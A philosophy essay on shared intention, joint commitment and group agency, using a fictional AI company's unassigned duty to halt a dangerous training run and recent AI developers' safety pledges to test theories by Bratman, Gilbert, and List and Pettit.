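Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, think that the circle reappears elsewhere. Bratman relies on participants who respond to each other in the right way, and who would help each other in at least some circumstances if a new problem arose. Gold and Sugden find the intuition behind these conditions clear, but object that he doesn't analyse how such responsiveness works, so readers have to supply their own understanding of cooperation. The account isn't strictly circular, because one can describe helping somebody without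 using the notion of a shared intention, but it leaves part of the explanation informal.

### One event with several agents

Ludwig also puts the "we" into the content of each person's intention, but he argues from grammar. Like many linguists, he follows Donald Davidson's 1967 proposal that sentences about actions are implicitly about events. On this view, "I sang the national anthem" means that there was an event of singing the national anthem and that I was its only agent.

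When "we" replaces "I", the sentence contains two expressions of quantity, "each of us" and "there is an event", and their order makes a difference. "Everyone loves someone" is ambiguous for the same reason, since it can mean that each person has a favourite or that one lucky person is everybody's. "We sang the national anthem" can therefore mean either of two things:

- For each of us, there was a singing of the anthem of which he or she was the only agent.
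- There was a singing of the anthem of which each of us was an agent and nobody else was.

These are the distributive and collective readings, and neither refers to a group that sings. Being an agent of an event, in the relevant sense, means contributing to it directly through one's own action. On its collective reading, "Ines and Omar ran the test" therefore means that there was one running of the test and that each of them, and nobody else, contributed to it in this way. This gives Ludwig an answer to the argument that because "I intend" refers to a person who intends, "we intend" must refer to a group that intends.

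On the collective reading, people can act together without doing so *intentionally*, as the three strangers did when they blew up the Golden Gate Bridge. For joint action to be intentional, Ludwig also requires each participant to intend that there be one event of which each of them is an agent, and that it come about according to a plan they share. The gangster doesn't intend this, since he doesn't mean his passenger to be an agent of the journey. Nor do Searle's business graduates, each of whom means to help humanity without reference to the others.

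Ludwig uses an example of two house painters to argue that acting together intentionally requires a shared plan. Both want to use the same brand of paint, but each wrongly believes that the other will insist on a rival brand. Each fills the other's can with the brand he wants, and they paint the house, each thinking that he has fooled the other. They may have intentionally painted the house together, but they didn't intentionally use that brand together, because neither meant to do so through a shared plan. The plan doesn't have to be detailed, since people can share a plan to reform campaign finance and agree on little else.

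Ludwig's reading of "we" removes one reason for believing in group agents, but one can accept it and still believe in them on other grounds. The two readings of "we" also don't directly explain a sentence about an organisation such as "Tarn halted the run", because its subject is singular. Anyone who treats "Tarn" as shorthand for some of its staff has to say which of them it stands for, and why.

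### Seumas Miller's collective ends

Seumas Miller (not the Miller whom Searle criticised) builds joint action from ends instead of shared intentions. A collective end is one that each participant has individually but that only their combined actions will realise. Ines and Omar each have the finished test as an end, know that the other has it too, and act to bring it about through what both of them do. Velleman's objection has less force here, since a person can aim at an end without having settled that it will come about. In *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, Miller (2005) concludes that we-intentions of Searle's special kind are "neither desirable nor necessary". He still needs to explain why Searle's business graduates, who seem to have a collective end, are not acting together. Miller also objects on moral grounds that Searle, as he reads him, makes rights and duties depend on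 people's collective acceptance of practices. On that view, there would be no human rights to respect in a society that had never respected them. By the same reasoning, Tarn could get rid of a moral duty to the public if everybody stopped recognising it, which is a good reason to side with Miller on this point.

### Stags, rabbits and the question people ask themselves

Bratman, Ludwig and Miller look for what is collective in the content of people's attitudes. The economist Michael Bacharach looked instead at the reasoning that produces an intention, and Gold and Sugden developed his idea. They were responding partly to a general weakness in simple reductive analyses, which the stag hunt game illustrates.

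Two hunters must each choose, without consulting the other, whether to hunt stag or rabbit. One person can catch a rabbit alone, but it takes two to catch a stag. Gold and Harbour give these payoffs:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 10 each | 0 for you, 7 for the other |
| **You hunt rabbit** | 7 for you, 0 for the other | 7 each |

Your best choice is to hunt whatever you expect the other person to hunt, since stag brings you 10 if you both hunt it and 0 if you hunt it alone, while rabbit brings you 7 whatever the other does. So both hunting stag and both hunting rabbit are Nash equilibria, meaning combinations in which each person's choice is the best response to the other's. Two stag hunters do better than two rabbit hunters, but rabbit is safer. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other person is more than 70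 per cent likely to hunt stag too.

Now suppose that people in this situation usually hunt rabbit, and that both hunters know this. Each hunter intends to hunt rabbit, believes that the other will too, and believes that the other expects them to hunt rabbit. These are the three conditions that Searle took from Tuomela and Miller, so by those conditions the hunters have we-intentions. But each is just catching their own dinner. Gold and Harbour add that if the two had really formed a collective intention, it would surely have been to hunt stag.

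The rabbit hunters example could describe any two people who avoid a risk because they expect others to avoid it, so it is harder to dismiss as a curiosity than Searle's business school example.

The example is less clearly a problem for Bratman. Gold and Sugden argue that his core conditions don't obviously exclude every equilibrium, because each player can intend the overall outcome and expect it to come about partly through the other's intention. But Bratman also requires each participant to aim at the success of the other's intention and to be willing, in some circumstances, to help. A rabbit hunter needn't meet these conditions, because he needn't care whether the other hunter eats. The example therefore refutes the simple analysis, but against Bratman it mostly shows how much his account depends on his informal conditions.

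In team reasoning, a person first asks "What should *we* do?" and only then "What is my part in it?". Gold and Sugden set it out as an argument that each member of a group can go through alone:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge in the group that every member wants a certain measure of the group's success to be as high as possible.
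4. It is common knowledge in the group that one particular combination of actions makes it highest.
5. So I should do my part of that combination.

People identify with a group, in this sense, when they think of it as a single unit acting for a single objective. Suppose the hunters measure their success by adding up their payoffs. Two stag hunters get a total of 20, two rabbit hunters get 14, and one of each gets 7. The total is highest when both hunt stag, so each concludes that she or he should hunt stag. On Gold and Sugden's view, an intention formed this way is collective, although it belongs to one person and may be simply to go and wait by the forest. The rabbit hunters' intentions are not collective, because each asked only "What should *I* do?". Two people who both hunt stag might not have a collective intention either, since each might have chosen stag only because the other seemed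 likely enough to do the same.

There is some evidence that people do reason like this. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players each pick "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both pick high, 1 each if both pick low, and nothing if they differ. It seems obvious that both should pick high, but standard game theory can't derive this from the assumption that both are rational, because each player who asks only "What should I do?" gets the answer "whatever the other does". Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which 54 of 56 students chose high, even when the payoffs were in the ratio 10 to 9. Team reasoning explains this in one step, but a player who thinks the other is picking at random will also choose high.

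Bacharach thought that whether people think of themselves as a team depends on how they frame the situation, and that they are more likely to do so when they can see that individual reasoning might leave everybody worse off. He did not claim that they ought to. He also allowed for a team reasoner who isn't sure that the other person is one. In the stag hunt, if anyone who doesn't think as a team member hunts rabbit, the rule "hunt stag if you think as a team member" beats the rule "hunt rabbit" only when each hunter has more than a 70 per cent chance of thinking that way. The threshold is the same for a hunter who reasons alone, so team reasoning doesn't make people more willing to risk hunting stag, but it does explain why people who trust each other would pick the better equilibrium.

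Gold and Sugden say their theory gives Searle what he asked for, because the notion of the group can't be removed from the reasoning. Critics of Searle may find that this leaves a similar difficulty, since the theory doesn't explain what it is to think of a group as a single unit. But it does at least replace an unexplained kind of intention with a question that people recognisably ask. The theory also doesn't make the hunters a group agent in the sense that matters for Tarn, since Gold and Sugden apply it to two strangers pushing a car, who have no decision procedure.

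### From two engineers to four thousand employees

Bratman says his subject is small groups without bosses, "duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors", whereas Tarn has bosses and, we can suppose, four thousand employees.

Shapiro thinks bosses are the smaller problem. He imagines friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia and appoint one of them captain, because on their last trip they couldn't coordinate in storms. They are still sailing together even though one of them is in charge. The captain also needs everyone's subplans to mesh, but she can give orders where equals would have to bargain. The crew intend to adopt her orders as their own subplans. With this change, Bratman's account could cover a test team with a leader.

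Large organisations are harder to account for, partly because many employees don't intend the group's overall activity. In Shapiro's example, Abel hires Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new, and will pay each of them for following his instructions. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting, and Baker says he doesn't care, because he will get his money anyway. Baker evidently never intended that *they* paint the house. But Shapiro thinks that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, the two will have intentionally painted it together. A programmer at a large software company may be in Baker's position, and so may someone at Tarn who writes test cases for a salary and doesn't care whether anybody runs them.

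A defender of Bratman could deny that Baker and Charlie paint the house together in any interesting sense, and say that Abel gets it painted by using both of them. Since Bratman offers only sufficient conditions, a defender could also accept the example as another way of acting together. Either way, we can't use Bratman's conditions to explain what Tarn's indifferent employees are doing.

The other obstacle is that most people in a large firm have never heard of one another. Bratman's answer to Velleman was that Ines can settle what she and Omar will do because his intention depends on hers. An employee in Tarn's accounts department has no such effect on an engineer who doesn't know she exists. Ludwig can handle part of this because he thinks people can intend to act with partners they can't name, provided they have some way of thinking of them as a group, such as "the people the organiser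 has recruited". Team reasoning can also work among strangers, as in Gold and Sugden's example of an underground movement whose members know only a few comrades but have all sworn the same oath. But Ludwig still requires each participant to intend the joint action, and a team reasoner has to identify with the group and know which combination of actions is best. Few of the four thousand will meet those conditions, and they don't have to if the firm is well run.

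Shapiro proposes that people act together when they follow a shared plan. Somebody must have designed the plan, at least in part, for them to carry out the joint activity. Each person must accept it, which means doing their own part and letting the others do theirs, and they must settle conflicts openly and peacefully. They needn't know everything in the plan or care whether it succeeds. This account describes a company much better than the duet example does. On this account, Bratman's cases are a special kind in which the participants have so little of a plan that they must work out most of it themselves. To do that, they do need to intend the whole activity.

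Tarn's safety policy is such a case. The company promises to halt a dangerous run but gives nobody the task. For the halt to happen, some people at Tarn would have to intend that they halt the run, notice that the plan is incomplete and fill in the missing part. Employees who intend only to do their own jobs are under no pressure to fill it in, and they could all follow the plan faithfully while the run continued.

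## Joint commitment and the promises developers make together

Suppose Ines and Omar notice the gap in Tarn's policy and decide to fill it themselves. On Thursday evening she will stop the training job and he will disable the automatic restart. On Thursday afternoon Omar says he has changed his mind. Ines will probably feel that he can't just decide that without asking her. On Bratman's account, Omar has dropped one of the intentions that made up their shared intention, so the shared intention is gone. If he has wronged her, it is for some other reason, such as an assurance he gave. Margaret Gilbert thinks he has wronged her simply because they were going to halt the run together.

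### How a joint commitment arises

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) starts with two people, Marta and José, walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta has the standing to demand that he walk on and to rebuke him for stopping. A bystander doesn't obviously have that standing. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have got her agreement first. Gilbert also thinks they could be walking to the bank together even if neither personally aims to get there. For example, Marta might plan to start a quarrel halfway there, and José might plan to complain about his knee.

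Gilbert explains all this by joint commitment, which works as follows:

1. Each party openly expresses a personal readiness to be committed, with the others, to a certain goal. Omar might say "let's do it", or just nod.
2. Once everybody has done this and it is common knowledge, the joint commitment exists. It commits them to pursue the goal "as a body", which means that through their separate actions they are to imitate, as far as they can, a single agent with that goal.
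3. Each party then owes the others whatever conduct the commitment requires of him or her. The others may demand it, and may rebuke anyone who fails to deliver.
4. Nobody can cancel the commitment alone. Unless the parties have understood otherwise, they all have to take part in cancelling it.

A joint commitment is a single commitment that two people make together, so it takes both of them to undo it. An exchange of conditional promises does not create one. If Ines says "I will if you will" and Omar answers "then I will", they have made two personal commitments, and Gilbert (2009) points out in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people can drop their own decisions at will.

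The third step needs the most argument. Gilbert borrows from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that to demand something, in the proper sense, is to demand it as one's own. A robber with a gun can order you to hand over your money, but he has no standing to demand it. Gilbert thinks that Omar's action on Thursday already belongs partly to Ines, because she helped to settle what he ought to do. The argument relies heavily on this metaphor of ownership. It isn't obvious that if I help to impose a constraint on you, your compliance becomes mine, and someone who doubts that Omar owes Ines anything is unlikely to be persuaded by the claim that his action is partly hers.

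Gilbert holds that two or more people constitute a plural subject if and only if they are jointly committed to doing something as a body, where "doing" includes intending, believing and accepting a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early passage in which she called a plural subject "a special kind of thing", but by 2009 she held that the label implies nothing beyond the joint commitment itself. On that reading, calling Ines and Omar a plural subject does not imply that a third being exists besides the two of them.

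### Owing without morality

Bratman thinks Gilbert has mistaken the obligations that usually result from acting together for a component of it. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) separates people's rough idea of what acting together is from their rough idea of what those who do it normally owe one another. He explains the first by interlocking intentions. He thinks the obligations have to come from principles that can be defended on their own merits, such as principles about giving assurances and leading others to rely on them.

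He has offered several cases in which people share an intention but seem to owe each other nothing. Two singers enjoy their duets, but each says publicly that she reserves the right to change her mind. In another, I threaten to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis with me tomorrow, and you agree. Or the two of us may intend to do something wicked together.

Gilbert replies that the singers have made a side agreement to carry on as if they had no obligations. In the other two cases she accepts that the obligations exist but denies that they are moral. You do owe me the tennis match, in that I have the standing to complain if you don't turn up. You may still be right to stay at home, and it may be wrong of me to complain. She also argues that moral principles about reliance can't fully explain these obligations. Such a principle may show that Omar is morally required to turn up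 on Thursday, but it doesn't show that Ines in particular may demand it of him. In one of her examples, Queenie stops dead on a long walk to town, and her companion Rom thinks that she can't do that because "we're on our way to the shops". This explanation seems complete without any mention of a promise or harm.

Rom's remark is good evidence for Gilbert's view. Gilbert's reply about the singers is weaker, because if she can explain every case without obligations by saying that the parties waived them, it's hard to see what could count against her view. Bratman also has the better argument about Marta and José. If each secretly intends to abandon the walk, their intentions explain why it breaks down, and nothing is left to explain why it would succeed. It therefore makes sense to predict whether the run will stop on Thursday from what Ines and Omar intend. Gilbert's theory is more useful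 for working out who could complain if it doesn't stop.

### Do people think they need permission to leave?

Both philosophers appeal to what people ordinarily think, which researchers can test. In *Normativity in joint action* (2019), two other philosophers, Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar, reported six studies that favoured the view that acting together carries obligations. They then tested Gilbert's more specific claim that nobody may leave without the others' agreement.

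For this experiment, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, recruited 214 American adults. Each read one of four stories about two people walking, in which one of them suddenly peels off. The stories differed in how much evidence they gave that the two were walking together, and in the fourth the walkers exchanged explicit promises. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how far the two were acting together, and whether the one who left had to seek permission. The median ratings were:

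| | No evidence | Slight evidence | More evidence | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acting together** | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Had to seek permission** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Readers of the third and fourth stories thought the walkers were acting together to the same degree, but most readers of the third didn't think the one who left needed permission. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that the duty to ask permission comes from making a promise. They report that in their earlier work people did expect someone who leaves to *tell* the others.

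This is a problem for Gilbert, though a smaller one than it looks. The difference in permission ratings between the third and fourth stories was not statistically significant. "Seek permission" is also a rather formal phrase for what Gilbert has in mind, since Queenie could have met the requirement by asking Rom whether he minded. But Gilbert claims to describe how ordinary people understand acting together, and a median of 1 out of 6 suggests that they understand it somewhat differently. Other evidence supports Gilbert against Bratman. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, found that people think participants in a joint action have obligations to one another even when the action is immoral.

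Children seem to pick up some of this early. In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had 36 three-year-olds in Germany play a puzzle game alongside a large puppet. The puppet asked half of the children "Will you play with me?" and then worked with each of them on one puzzle board. The other half played on their own boards while the puppet worked on an identical one nearby. The puppet then stopped on her way to fetch some blocks because her cap had fallen off, knocked over a puzzle board, stole the last pieces and became reluctant to do her part.

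Across this experiment and a follow-up, children who had agreed to play together were more likely to wait for the puppet, help her and take over her role. There was no clear evidence that they were less likely to tell on her for cheating or more likely to share the reward equally. Some of these results have an obvious alternative explanation. For example, when the puppet knocked over the shared board, she spoiled the child's own puzzle, so the child had a selfish reason to help repair it. The incident with the cap is better evidence because the child gained little by waiting.

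*Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes an earlier experiment that points the same way. Three-year-olds tried harder to bring back an adult who had unexpectedly stopped playing if the children had accepted an explicit invitation to play together, but two-year-olds showed no such difference. Gräfenhain and colleagues also cite evidence that children of three and over expect partners either to carry on or to take leave in some way. This expectation resembles the American adults' view and is weaker than what Gilbert requires.

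None of this shows that a three-year-old thinks the puppet has a *right* to her help. *The Sense of Commitment* also raises the possibility that commitment in the strict sense, which involves common knowledge, may not apply to young children at all. The experiments do suggest that an agreement to play together makes a difference to children long before they could understand a philosophical definition of such an agreement.

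### Circles and crowds

Two critics have accused Gilbert of explaining joint commitment in terms of itself. Tuomela objects that, on her account, people become jointly committed by expressing their readiness to be jointly committed, which leaves the notion unexplained. Gilbert can answer that she is describing how a joint commitment comes about, not what it is. Couples get married by saying they want to be married, and nobody thinks this makes marriage a circular idea. Deborah Tollefsen objects that the parties must already have the concept of a plural subject before they can form one. Gilbert replies that "plural subject" is her own technical term, which she defines through joint commitment. But then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, ordinary people need at least an implicit grasp of some very technical ideas.

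The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a harder problem. People express their readiness by communicating, and communicating is something they do together. If everything people do together requires a joint commitment, Ines and Omar needed one before they could make their first. The best solution is to allow a simpler kind of acting together that doesn't involve joint commitment. Gilbert's theory would then cover agreements and undertakings, but not everything people do together. This narrower scope would matter little for understanding promises between companies.

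Size is another difficulty, because Gilbert allows for parties who don't know one another and extends her theory to whole countries. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Theory of Political Obligation*, she argues that belonging to a political society consists in being obliged to support its institutions. But if everyone has to take part in cancelling a joint commitment, one citizen who refuses could apparently hold millions of others to a constitution they all want to replace. On Gilbert's account, people can also be jointly committed through a procedure they have accepted, such as letting one member decide for them, so she could answer that the same procedure can release them.

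Tuomela doubts that someone on IBM's assembly line has ever expressed readiness, even silently, for IBM to hold a belief about its profits. Gilbert suggests that the board of directors is the plural subject, and that a convention makes the board's beliefs count as the company's. This could explain how Tarn adopted its safety policy without consulting an accountant who has never heard of it. But the directors would then owe the obligations to one another. They could rebuke one another for ignoring the policy, but the engineers would owe them nothing under it unless the engineers had joined the commitment in some other way.

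### Pledges made alone and pledges made together

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once made a promise much like Tarn's. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

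In Gilbert's terms, Anthropic needed nobody's agreement to do this. A policy that a firm sets for itself is like a personal decision, which the person who made it can rescind. Anthropic's leaders may well have been jointly committed to one another to uphold the pledge, but they could also cancel it together. Outsiders who had relied on the pledge may have a moral complaint of the sort Bratman has in mind, but they were never parties to a joint commitment, so Gilbert's theory gives them no standing to demand the pause.

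The exception for competitors is what one would expect from a player in a stag hunt who doubts that the other will cooperate. A developer that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages of pausing, and the public gains little if everyone else carries on. A joint commitment between rivals would help, because each would owe the others a pause and none could cancel that obligation on its own.

In September 2026 two developers made similar promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, proposing that developers admit embedded outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would match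 the commitment.

The two promises did not form a joint commitment, even though both were public and each company knew about the other's. Anthropic did not make its promise as part of a shared one that required OpenAI, and matching a commitment only creates a second one with the same content. If OpenAI quietly shut its evaluators out, Anthropic could call this disappointing or unwise, but it could hardly say "you can't just decide that", as Ines could to Omar. Elon Musk's post, "Dario is right", expressed agreement with an opinion but no readiness to do anything. Of Amodei's three proposals, coordination on pace would most need a joint commitment between rival developers, and no company can adopt it alone.

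The White House accord is a better candidate for a joint commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Signing the same document is a very open expression of readiness to commit together. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, but neither fact rules out a joint commitment on Gilbert's account. People usually enter joint commitments voluntarily and still can't withdraw unilaterally, and the obligations she describes aren't legal ones. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but on her view these obligations aren't moral ones either.

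What the signatories expressed readiness to do matters more. Each company may have undertaken only to manage its own conduct, with one document for convenience. Or they may have undertaken as a body to see that all six do so, and only this would be a joint commitment. One test is whether Meta would have any more right to object than a newspaper would if xAI dismissed its auditor. The phrase "self-police" suggests that it wouldn't. "Voluntary" might also mean that every signatory understood that it could leave at will. Gilbert also has an example of this, in which Patty and Fred meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together for as long as it suits them both, so either can stop without asking.

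Trump also said that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to an October report in Gizmodo. If the companies had agreed to let an overseer decide what the accord requires of them, the overseer's decisions would jointly commit them, as a government's decisions may jointly commit its citizens. An appointment by the president alone doesn't show that the companies agreed to this.

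The comparison also assumes that a company can be a party to a joint commitment. Amodei and Altman can express their readiness to commit, but whether this commits Anthropic and OpenAI, or only the two men, depends on whether an organisation can make a decision through its officers.

### The people outside the agreement

Suppose the companies can be parties and the accord is a joint commitment in the full sense. Google then owes its audits to the other signatories, but under that commitment it owes nothing to a hospital that would lose power if an AI model broke into the grid. The hospital did not help make the commitment, so it has no standing to demand that anyone keep it. The signatories could also agree to cancel the accord, and the hospital would have no complaint of Gilbert's kind.

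By contrast, Tarn's rivals can't release it from its safety duty to the grid's customers. One could try to make the customers parties to the commitment, but publishing a policy on a website doesn't do that, because the people who read it haven't expressed readiness to be committed to anything. A regulator might accept an undertaking on the public's behalf, and a legislature can impose a duty without anyone's readiness, but the duty then rests mainly on the regulator's authority or the statute.

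Joint commitments between developers could still be useful to the public, because rivals are often well placed to notice that a company has dropped an audit and would have the standing to object. But their usefulness depends on what the developers have committed to. Suppose that Tarn and a competitor agree to hide their worst test results from the regulator. On Gilbert's account, each now owes the other its silence and can rebuke the other for speaking. She would add that neither should keep the agreement. The agreement endangers people who were never party to it, and this reason for breaking it doesn't come from joint commitment.

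## How an organisation comes to have judgements of its own

If Sam Altman's word is to commit OpenAI and not only himself, OpenAI must be able to decide things. Tarn must be able to as well, since it can hardly keep or break a duty to halt a run if it can't reach a view about halting. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, states the conditions that he and Philip Pettit set for any agent, human or not:

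1. It has states that represent how things are, which do the work of beliefs.
2. It has states that specify how things should be, which do the work of aims.
3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those aims and in line with those beliefs, and it responds to new information.

These conditions are easy to meet. List grants that one can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. He prefers general conditions because a definition specific to groups would leave open what groups have in common with people, animals and robots. The conditions also don't require consciousness, and Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, states that his view is compatible with denying any collective consciousness. An entity must meet these three conditions to bear a moral duty, but meeting them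 isn't enough.

A company makes many connected judgements, which can conflict, unlike those of a thermostat, which has only one belief at a time. If Tarn judges both that the run must halt and that it must not, an engineer who wants to carry out Tarn's decision can't tell what to do. A group agent's judgements must therefore be consistent enough to guide action, and this is surprisingly hard to achieve by voting.

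### Three votes on a dangerous model

Suppose Tarn fills the gap in its safety policy by giving the decision to a committee of three, Ruth, Dev and Karin. Under the new rules, Tarn halts a run if and only if the model's capability is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate. The members vote on each point by majority:

| | The capability is dangerous | The safeguards are inadequate | Halt the run |
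|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Dev** | yes | no | no |
| **Karin** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent. Dev thinks the model is dangerous but trusts the safeguards, while Karin distrusts the safeguards but doubts that the model could do much damage. Yet a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

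The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first noticed this pattern in courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, repeat their example of three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable. The judges' votes match those of Tarn's committee. Pettit calls the problem the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons from shared considerations.

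Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members reason privately and vote only on whether to halt the training run. The motion loses by two votes to one, so the run continues. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote only on the two premises, and the decision follows logically from the results. Both premises pass, so the run stops. The members hold the same opinions under both procedures, so whether a model that can break into a power grid continues training depends on which votes the chair calls.

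Pettit points out a third possibility, which is to keep the vote against halting and give up a premise. The committee could record that the capability is dangerous and that Tarn need not halt, and infer that the safeguards are adequate, although two of the three members think they aren't. This is as consistent as the premise-based verdict, and it might appeal to a firm that badly wants to finish its run.

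### Why a cleverer voting rule won't help

List and Pettit asked whether some other way of combining votes would avoid the problem. They considered groups of at least two people who judge at least two independent propositions, the conjunction of the two, and the negation of that conjunction. At Tarn, "halt" plays the part of the conjunction, since the rules make it equivalent to "dangerous and inadequate". They wanted the group's judgements to have three properties:

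- **Completeness:** for every proposition at issue, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- **Consistency:** the group never accepts both.
- **Deductive closure:** the group accepts every proposition at issue that follows from others it accepts.

They also set three conditions on the rule that turns members' judgements into the group's:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided each member's own judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. The committee can't count on its members happening to agree.
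- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who casts which vote, so Ruth has no more say than Dev.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If two votes are enough for "dangerous", two votes are enough for "halt".

Their theorem is that no rule meets all these requirements. The votes at Tarn prove it for a committee of three. "Dangerous", "inadequate" and "don't halt" each have two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two, and systematicity means the rule must treat the three propositions alike, so the committee accepts either all of them or none. If it accepts all of them, closure commits it to "halt" too, which contradicts "don't halt". If it accepts none, completeness commits it to "halt", from which "dangerous" follows, although the committee didn't accept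 "dangerous". The same argument works for any larger odd number if one adds pairs of members who vote in opposite ways on every proposition. An even-numbered committee can split equally on "halt", and then the rule must accept both "halt" and its negation or neither.

The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity doesn't help. A group has to give up at least one of the proof's conditions, and List and Pettit go through the options.

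Tarn could give up universal domain by trying to bring its members' views closer together. For instance, majority voting gives consistent judgements if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, the supporters are on one side and the opponents on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. Ruth, Dev and Karin can't be lined up this way, and Tarn can encourage them to talk but can't order them to agree.

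It could give up anonymity and let one person decide. List and Pettit think many companies do something like this with their directors.

Tarn could give up completeness and accept only what a large majority supports. With *k* propositions to settle, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. Tarn has three propositions, so each would need the support of more than two-thirds of the committee, which means all three members. Ruth, Dev and Karin do not all agree on any proposition, so the committee would have no view and the run would continue unless Tarn's policy made halting the default.

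The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the committee votes on the premises but derives the conclusion. List and Pettit consider systematicity the most debatable of the three conditions on the rule, and it seems the least harmful to give up in this case because Tarn's policy already treats the danger and the safeguards as the reasons for halting. But groups often disagree about which propositions are the reasons and which is the conclusion. Someone who is sure that the run ought to continue may start from that judgement and adjust their views on the danger and the safeguards to fit it.

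### Judgements that most members reject

If Tarn uses the premise-based procedure, the committee judges that the run must halt, even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. A group can also reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. List and Pettit imagine a firm owned by its employees, who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees accepts two of these premises and rejects a different one, so all three oppose buying the guard. Yet each premise has a majority, so the premise-based procedure commits the firm to buying it.

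The committee's judgement about halting can change even when no member's opinion about halting does. Suppose Karin comes round to Dev's view that the model is dangerous but the safeguards are good enough. The votes on halting are the same as before, one in favour and two against. But only Ruth now thinks the safeguards are inadequate, so that premise fails and the run continues. The committee's judgement depends on what its members think about the danger and the safeguards, and on how the procedure combines their votes. It can't change unless a member changes a vote or somebody changes the procedure.

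Pettit calls this practice "collectivizing reason" and argues that groups which adopt it are intentional subjects in their own right. The voting example can't establish that claim, because a pollster could ask three strangers the same questions and combine their answers in the same way, and nobody would think a new agent had appeared.

Pettit has a better argument from what happens over time. A group that makes decisions for long enough will face a question that its earlier decisions have settled, even if its members never agreed on their reasons. List and Pettit's example is a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, a simple majority vote could contradict those decisions. Tarn's committee could face the same problem if it judged the capability dangerous in March and the safeguards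 inadequate in May. To act as one agent, the committee has to keep track of what it has decided, notice conflicts and revise something when they arise, none of which the pollster's strangers do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Pettit's 2001 argument that intentions require a minimum of rationality, which groups reach only by collectivising reason. It then questions whether consistency, closure and completeness are really the minimum. They are more than the minimum if people are the standard, since most of us hold conflicting beliefs and have no opinion on many questions that matter to our plans. A more plausible requirement is that the group usually notices and repairs the conflicts that would stop it from acting. This weaker requirement is enough for Tarn, though it makes agency a matter of degree.

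The premise-based procedure can also give members a reason to vote dishonestly. Dev wants the run to continue, and he can get his way by voting that the capability is harmless, which he doesn't believe. "Dangerous" then fails by two votes to one. Critics of List and Pettit argue that a group whose members vote strategically will form false beliefs of a kind we wouldn't expect an agent to have. This is a serious practical defect, and a safety committee might reduce it by making members defend their votes against the test results. It is a weaker objection to group agency, because people's wishes distort their beliefs too, and they are still agents.

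### From three people to a company

Even if the committee has a judgement, someone has to explain why it is Tarn's and not merely that of three employees. In an influential 1979 answer, the American philosopher Peter French held that a corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is an organisation chart, which settles who may decide what and who reports to whom. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's, including its procedures and basic policies. When staff act within this structure, it combines their separate intentions and actions into a corporate decision. So Tarn decides when Ruth, Dev and Karin vote at a properly called meeting on a question the policy assigns to them, but not when they reach the same conclusion over lunch.

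Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, similarly distinguishes a company from people who just do something together. A company has offices whose holders can speak and decide for it, and it can outlive everyone who currently works there. He also describes a simpler way for a company to have an aim that none of its members has. For example, a board may settle on a sales target as a compromise between its members' proposals.

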